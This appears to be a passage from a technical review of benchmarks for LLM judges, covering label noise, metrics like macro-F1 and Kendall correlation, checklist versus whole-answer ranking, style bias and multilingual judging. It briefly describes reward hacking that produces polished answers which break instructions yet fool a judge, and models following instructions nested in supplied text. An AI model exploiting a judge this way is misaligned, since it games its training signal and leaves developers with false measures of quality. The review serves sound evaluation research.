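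Models produced most of the labels. Four judges first marked every answer against its whole list of requirements, and the researchers threw out the decisions on which all four agreed. The same judges then judged each remaining requirement separately. If they now agreed, the decision went into the Easy set (2,034 items). If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' explanations and made their own decisions. The Hard set (1,452 items) contains the decisions on which these two agreed, and the rest were dropped.

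The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements the answer meets and its accuracy on those the answer fails. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks use as their judge, fell from 84.4% on Easy to 56.0% on Hard. On Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

The top scores are hard to interpret. When two people labelled a sample of 160 items from both sets, they agreed with the benchmark's labels 85.0% of the time. In an earlier trial on disputed cases, the method matched human labels 85.4% of the time. If about 15% of the Hard labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 85%, which o3 and Gemini 3 Pro have already reached. The top scorer, o3, also helped write the Hard labels, so any mistake it shared with DeepSeek-R1 counts as a correct answer. The Hard set is better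 for showing that GPT-4o is a poor judge of difficult requirements than for ranking the leaders.

Pan and colleagues also compared judging one requirement at a time with judging the whole list at once. When asked to give reasons before each verdict, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% one at a time and 70.4% on whole lists, and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. Asking for reasons raised scores by 6.7 to 9.0 points under either method. The benchmark probably exaggerates the advantage of judging requirements separately, because it contains only items on which judges disagreed when they marked whole lists. Judging separately also takes more calls to the model, with ten needed for an answer with ten requirements.

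The marking method and the judge can substantially change a benchmark result. Three judges marked the same set of answers by a small Qwen model. When they marked each whole list at once without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 scored the answers 55% and GPT-4o scored them 80%. When they decided on each item separately and gave reasons, the three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A published score for instruction following may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the model being tested.

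*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, May 2026) uses human labels and allows for partial success. It has 141 instructions with 653 requirements, each labelled yes, partial or no. One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The model's answer meets the requirement for two grammatical sentences but breaks the one about the letter, because it contains "A fox hops near a lone tree". Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the set and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

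Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a judge on this set because 555 of the 653 labels are yes. A judge that approved everything would score 85.0%, and eight of the eleven judge configurations scored lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 85.8%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 85.3%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 82.8% with reasoning switched on.

Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1. The F1 score for a label combines two rates, how often the judge is right when it uses the label and how many of the true cases it finds:

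F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes", "partial" and "no". The judge that approves everything gets 0.92 for "yes" and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.64, while the small Qwen model scored 0.53. Judges did worst on "partial", and most labelled partly met requirements "yes" more often than "partial". In training, this error would give a model full marks for incomplete work. But there are only 33 "partial" cases, and one small model wrote all the answers, so small differences between judges mean little.

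The benchmark also measures stability. When judges repeated each decision five times with some randomness in their replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of requirements and the Qwen model on 24.2%. Switching on reasoning raised Haiku's accuracy from 82.2% to 84.8% but also raised its share of unstable verdicts to 14.1%. Rewriting the answers in ways that preserved every label changed 3.6% to 7.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Verdicts changed from wrong to correct about as often as from correct to wrong, so a more stable judge is not necessarily more accurate.

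### Ranking many answers for training

Some training methods sample several answers to one prompt, have a judge score them, and push the model towards the higher-scoring ones. The judge therefore has to rank the whole group sensibly, including the mediocre answers. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well judges do this.

The benchmark has 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. 393 of the instructions are single requests, 202 come from longer conversations, and 247 test whether a model obeys a system prompt. The instructions have 5.4 requirements each on average. For each instruction, one model wrote eight answers, and the researchers later dropped any answer that wasn't part of a usable comparison. Scripts checked some of the requirements. For the rest, two people independently decided whether each answer met each requirement, and an inspector settled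 their disagreements. Answers met 74.6% of the requirements.

The number of requirements met is not always enough to order two answers. Suppose someone asks for a recommendation of a novel in under 60 words that names the author and doesn't reveal the ending, and a model writes four answers:

| Answer | Under 60 words | Names the author | Keeps the ending secret | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
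| A | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| B | Yes | No | No | 1/3 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 2/3 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |

A and C each meet two requirements, but neither is clearly better, because the choice depends on whether a spoiler is worse than a few extra words. C meets more requirements than B, but B is short enough and C isn't, so a reader who needs a short answer could reasonably prefer B. Wen and colleagues record a preference for answer v over answer u only if v does at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one. With j equal to 1 for a requirement that an answer meets and 0 for one that it fails, the conditions are:

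j(v, k) ≥ j(u, k) for every requirement k

j(v, k) > j(u, k) for at least one k

Economists call this Pareto dominance. In the example, D beats A, B and C, and A beats B. The other two pairs have no recorded preference, so a judge can order them either way without losing points.

Kendall's rank correlation measures how well a judge's order fits the recorded preferences. If the judge gives no ties, the correlation is the number of preferences the judge gets right minus the number it gets wrong, divided by the total. A judge that ranks the answers D, C, B, A gets three right and one wrong, so its correlation is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The benchmark uses a version that adjusts for ties and averages the result over the instructions.

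A judge can use a checklist, deciding whether each answer meets each requirement and scoring the answer by the share it meets. It can also compare whole answers in pairs, and the results determine the ranking. The table shows both methods, F1 for violated requirements, and the accuracy that Wen and colleagues measured for the same judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

| Judge | F1 for violations | Rank correlation, checklist | Rank correlation, whole answers | LLMBar adversarial |
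|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.744 | 0.755 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 | 88.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 | 85.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.133 | 88.1% |

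If there were no ties, Gemini 3 Pro's correlation of 0.609 would mean it got about 80% of the preferences right, and the human correlation of 0.755 would mean about 88%. The human figure comes from annotators who had not worked on the labels. Newer models have since come out, so the gap between AI judges and people may have narrowed.

Noticing violations is the main difficulty. For the judges in the table that used a checklist, F1 on requirements that the answers meet ranges from 0.853 to 0.909. A judge that approved everything would score about 0.85, with 74.6% precision and 100% recall, so Qwen3-32B's 0.853 is no better than approving everything. Its F1 for violations, 0.336, is much more informative. Missing a violation also damages the ranking. If a judge overlooks the spoiler in answer A, then A and D both score 3/3, and a model in training gets the same reward for giving away the ending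 as for keeping it secret.

Switching off thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it replies, made judges worse. GLM-4.6's correlation with a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.285 to 0.253. The losses were smaller when the judges compared whole answers. Taking a majority of five runs raised GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, but Qwen3-32B's only from 0.285 to 0.296. GLM-4.6's gain is larger than repeated voting on LLMBar would suggest, perhaps because its errors on single requirements vary more from run to run.

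In some instructions, the user's request deliberately conflicts with the system prompt, which should take priority. Most judges that compared whole answers did worse than guessing on these. GLM-4.6 had a correlation of −0.568, so it usually preferred the answer that followed the user's request and violated the system prompt. LLMBar could not have revealed this weakness because it has no system prompts.

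### What the LLMBar scores no longer separate

Wen and colleagues conclude that LLMBar is nearing saturation, and the last column of the table supports this. Five of the judges score between 85.3% and 88.7% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, although their whole-answer correlations on IF-RewardBench range from 0.133 to 0.513. Because some of LLMBar's labels are wrong or arbitrary, strong judges' scores have little room left to differ. LLMBar can still identify weak judges, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 43.9%.

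Qwen3-32B's 82.1% is much higher than the 67.8% that Yang and colleagues measured over all 419 pairs. The prompt used for IF-RewardBench puts instruction following first, and the model ran in thinking mode. Either could account for the difference. Skywork's result is also odd, because this small reward model matched DeepSeek-V3.2 on LLMBar but had less than half of DeepSeek-V3.2's correlation on IF-RewardBench. Skywork's LLMBar score may be partly due to training on similar or identical pairs, as Land and Bikel suspected, though IF-RewardBench is also harder for any reward model that scores an answer as a whole.

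To find out which benchmark best predicts how useful a judge is in practice, the researchers collected 300 new instructions from a chat service and had one of the 16 models write eight answers to each. Fifteen judges each picked the best answer, and people measured the share of requirements that the chosen answers met. Among judges that compared whole answers, this share ranged from 79.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, which ranked answers no better than chance on IF-RewardBench, to 85.7%.

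IF-RewardBench predicted these results best. Across the 15 judges, the Kendall correlation between their results on IF-RewardBench and the quality of the answers they picked is about 0.83, calculated from the published scores. For LLMBar it is about 0.63, and two other instruction-following benchmarks do no better. The test favours IF-RewardBench somewhat, because the new answers came from the same 16 models as the benchmark's answers and people labelled them by the same procedure. The test is still the most relevant evidence for a developer who wants a judge to choose among one model's answers.

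### Misleading style or controlled style

IF-RewardBench leaves out the pairs that LLMBar seeks. All the answers to an instruction come from one model, which keeps their style similar. Reviewers then removed preferences between answers that differed greatly in style, format or writing quality, especially when the answer that followed the instruction less well was better written. They also removed unclear cases, such as two answers that break the same requirement to different degrees. In total, they kept 71.2% of the preferences. In the novel example, if A were a charming paragraph that gave away the ending and D were flat but correct, the reviewers would have dropped the pair.

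This control kept the answers in IF-RewardBench close in length. The better ones average 1,276 characters and the worse ones 1,248, and the better answer is longer in 49.35% of pairs. A judge therefore gains almost nothing by favouring either long or short answers. On RewardBench, by contrast, always choosing the shorter answer beats guessing.

When the two answers in a pair are matched in style, a mistake is fairly good evidence that the judge missed a violation or misread the instruction. On an adversarial pair, the judge may have missed the fault, or detected it but given more weight to the wrong answer's polish. A checklist may help a judge that misses faults, while one that detects them needs to give them more weight.

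A benchmark that controls for style can't show how a judge performs when the more polished answer is worse at following instructions. Suppose two judges are both right on 85% of pairs with similar style. When someone polishes the worse answers without fixing their faults, one judge falls to 82% and the other to 60%. IF-RewardBench would rate them equally, although the second would be a dangerous source of rewards. An adversarial test would reveal the difference, but a score of 60% wouldn't show how much of the error came from polish. Testing the second judge on both versions of the same pairs shows that it gets 15% wrong without the added polish, and that polish adds 25 points. RM-Bench crosses content with style in much the same way, though mostly for factual errors.

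Researchers also disagree about which pairs are realistic. LMArena objects to wrong answers made by altering good ones, because reward models don't see such answers in training. Groups of answers from one model, as in IF-RewardBench, are closer to what a judge sees when training starts. But reward hacking may later produce the polished failures that the IF-RewardBench reviewers removed. A team that trains a model against a judge for a long time needs the controlled test to choose the judge and an adversarial test to find what the model could exploit.

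### Finding out which polish misleads

A judge's score on an adversarial benchmark doesn't show which feature misled it. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) ran six judges on LLMBar and other benchmarks and looked for patterns in the errors. They kept a pattern only if most judges also failed on further examples of it. The resulting test, EvalBiasBench, has 80 cases covering six biases.

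| Bias | What the attractive wrong answer does |
|---|---|
| Length | Goes on for longer |
| Concreteness | Adds sources, figures or technical terms |
| Empty reference | Discusses a text that the user forgot to include |
| Content continuation | Continues the supplied text instead of doing the task |
| Nested instruction | Answers a question that appears inside the supplied text |
| Familiar knowledge | Gives a well-known fact or saying in place of the one requested |

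LLMBar's pair about having "smaller fish to fry" is an example of familiar knowledge. An example of an empty reference is a request to summarise an article that the user forgot to attach. The right answer asks for the article, and the wrong one summarises a made-up article.

Differences in length could easily distort the results for the other five biases. Park and colleagues found that one of their judges became much less accurate when the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one, so in those five categories they edited the answers to keep the wrong one less than twice as long. They included a case only when all of them agreed on which answer was right.

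EvalBiasBench has 80 cases, or about 13 per bias on average. If a judge gets 10 of 13 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 92%, so the benchmark can help identify biases to investigate but can't measure them precisely. It is also not independent of LLMBar, because judges' errors on LLMBar helped define its bias categories. More than a third of the 8,504 debiasing examples in the OffsetBias judge's training data came from a method adapted from LLMBar's GPTInst, so that judge's high LLMBar score may partly reflect training on similar pairs.

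*BiasScope*, from February 2026, automates the search. The procedure starts with seven known biases and works in rounds:

1. A large "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the wrong answers in RewardBench to appeal to one of the known biases.
2. The judge under study assesses the pairs. When it picks a wrong answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on the explanation.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges any that overlap.
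4. To test a proposed bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench to appeal to it. If the judge's error rate goes up, the bias joins the list for the next round.

The procedure accepted between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small and medium-sized judges. These include preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source's exact wording. Rewriting the wrong answers raised the judges' error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 points on average.

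The counts are probably too high. Step 4 accepts any increase in errors, so a rewrite with no real effect that changed a few verdicts at random could pass about half the time. Length may also explain more than the researchers allow. On RewardBench, rewriting the wrong answers raised the error rates of two judges by about 21 points, but the increase was only 2.2 points after the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length. Either the judges had favoured longer answers or the cuts removed the appealing material. The researchers nevertheless take the remaining increase as evidence that length is not the key factor.

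The same project produced a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. The researchers made ten biased versions of each wrong answer in a 620-pair edition of JudgeBench, then kept the 1,341 pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both orders. People checked these and removed 163 in which the two answers reached the same result, leaving 1,178. The new wrong answers are only 8.4% longer than the old ones. Error rates for the five strong models tested ranged from 20.4% for Doubao-Seed-1.6 to 74.7% for GPT-4o. Selecting pairs that one model fails on raises the same doubts as LLMBar's ChatGPT filter, so these rates don't show how often bias misleads judges in ordinary use. Most of the pairs are problems with a correct solution, so the set tests whether a judge can spot a polished wrong solution more than whether it reads the request.

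### Judging in other languages

All the pairs in LLMBar, JudgeBench and MCJudgeBench are in English. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, has 2,205 pairs in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, one person chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Relevance, which means completing the user's request, comes closest to instruction following.

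Twelve judges were given the same choices as people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, matching people's labels 68.8% of the time, but always giving the most common label for each language and criterion would match 66.0%. Many of people's labels are ties, including 94.6% of those for safety, and the judges chose ties far less often. On macro-F1, which counts each type of label equally however common it is, Gemini scored 49.4%, compared with 28.3% for always giving the most common label.

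Differences between languages are hard to interpret. Judges agreed with people most in Hindi, where annotators called the answers equally natural in 2.5% of pairs, compared with 95.1% in French. Only 15 annotators covered all seven languages, so this contrast may reflect a few people's habits, and judges that avoid ties will agree better with annotators who also avoid them. Each language other than English has only about 20 instructions. Each pair has only one label, so the researchers could not measure how often annotators agree with each other. A team that needs a judge for Yoruba can use PRIMEAPE to look for obvious failures, but it should collect more pairs of its own before relying on a score.

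PRIMEAPE also compares how often judges and people prefer the longer answer. When the answers were of similar length, judges chose the longer one for overall quality about as often as people did. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. Longer answers also differ in content, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Judging each criterion in a separate call helped in RubricEval but not here. When judges had to give reasons, it lowered macro-F1 by 3.0 points compared with judging all five criteria together. The results may differ because a requirement such as "under 60 words" can be checked by itself, whereas naturalness and overall quality are matters of taste. A developer can't assume that a procedure that works for checklists will also work for preferences.

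A clear and coherent explanation from a judge is poor evidence that its verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' explanations in three languages, without the instruction or the answers, and work out which verdict each one supported. When a judge disagreed with the human label, readers could still identify the judge's verdict from 87% of its explanations.

### Matching the test to the use

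Most teams need a public benchmark to rule out weak judges, and then a few hundred labelled answers from their own system. The table gives a starting point for each use and the main weakness in a judge that the test would miss.

| Use of the judge | Suitable test | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the answer that follows the instruction | LLMBar, with natural and adversarial scores kept apart | Differences between the strongest judges; system prompts and long conversations |
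| Picking the correct solution | JudgeBench | Whether the judge notices what the user asked for |
| Checking each requirement | RubricEval for breadth, MCJudgeBench for partly met requirements | Errors shared with the models that labelled RubricEval; rare failures in MCJudgeBench, which has few examples |
| Ranking one model's answers for training | IF-RewardBench | Polished answers that break the instruction |
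| Resisting polish | LLMBar's adversarial pairs, then EvalBiasBench or BiasScope to look for causes | How often polish misleads the judge in ordinary use |
| Judging in other languages | PRIMEAPE, plus local pairs | Instruction following separate from taste; disagreement between annotators |
| Predicting which chat model people prefer | MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena votes | Whether the judge reads the instruction or follows the surface |
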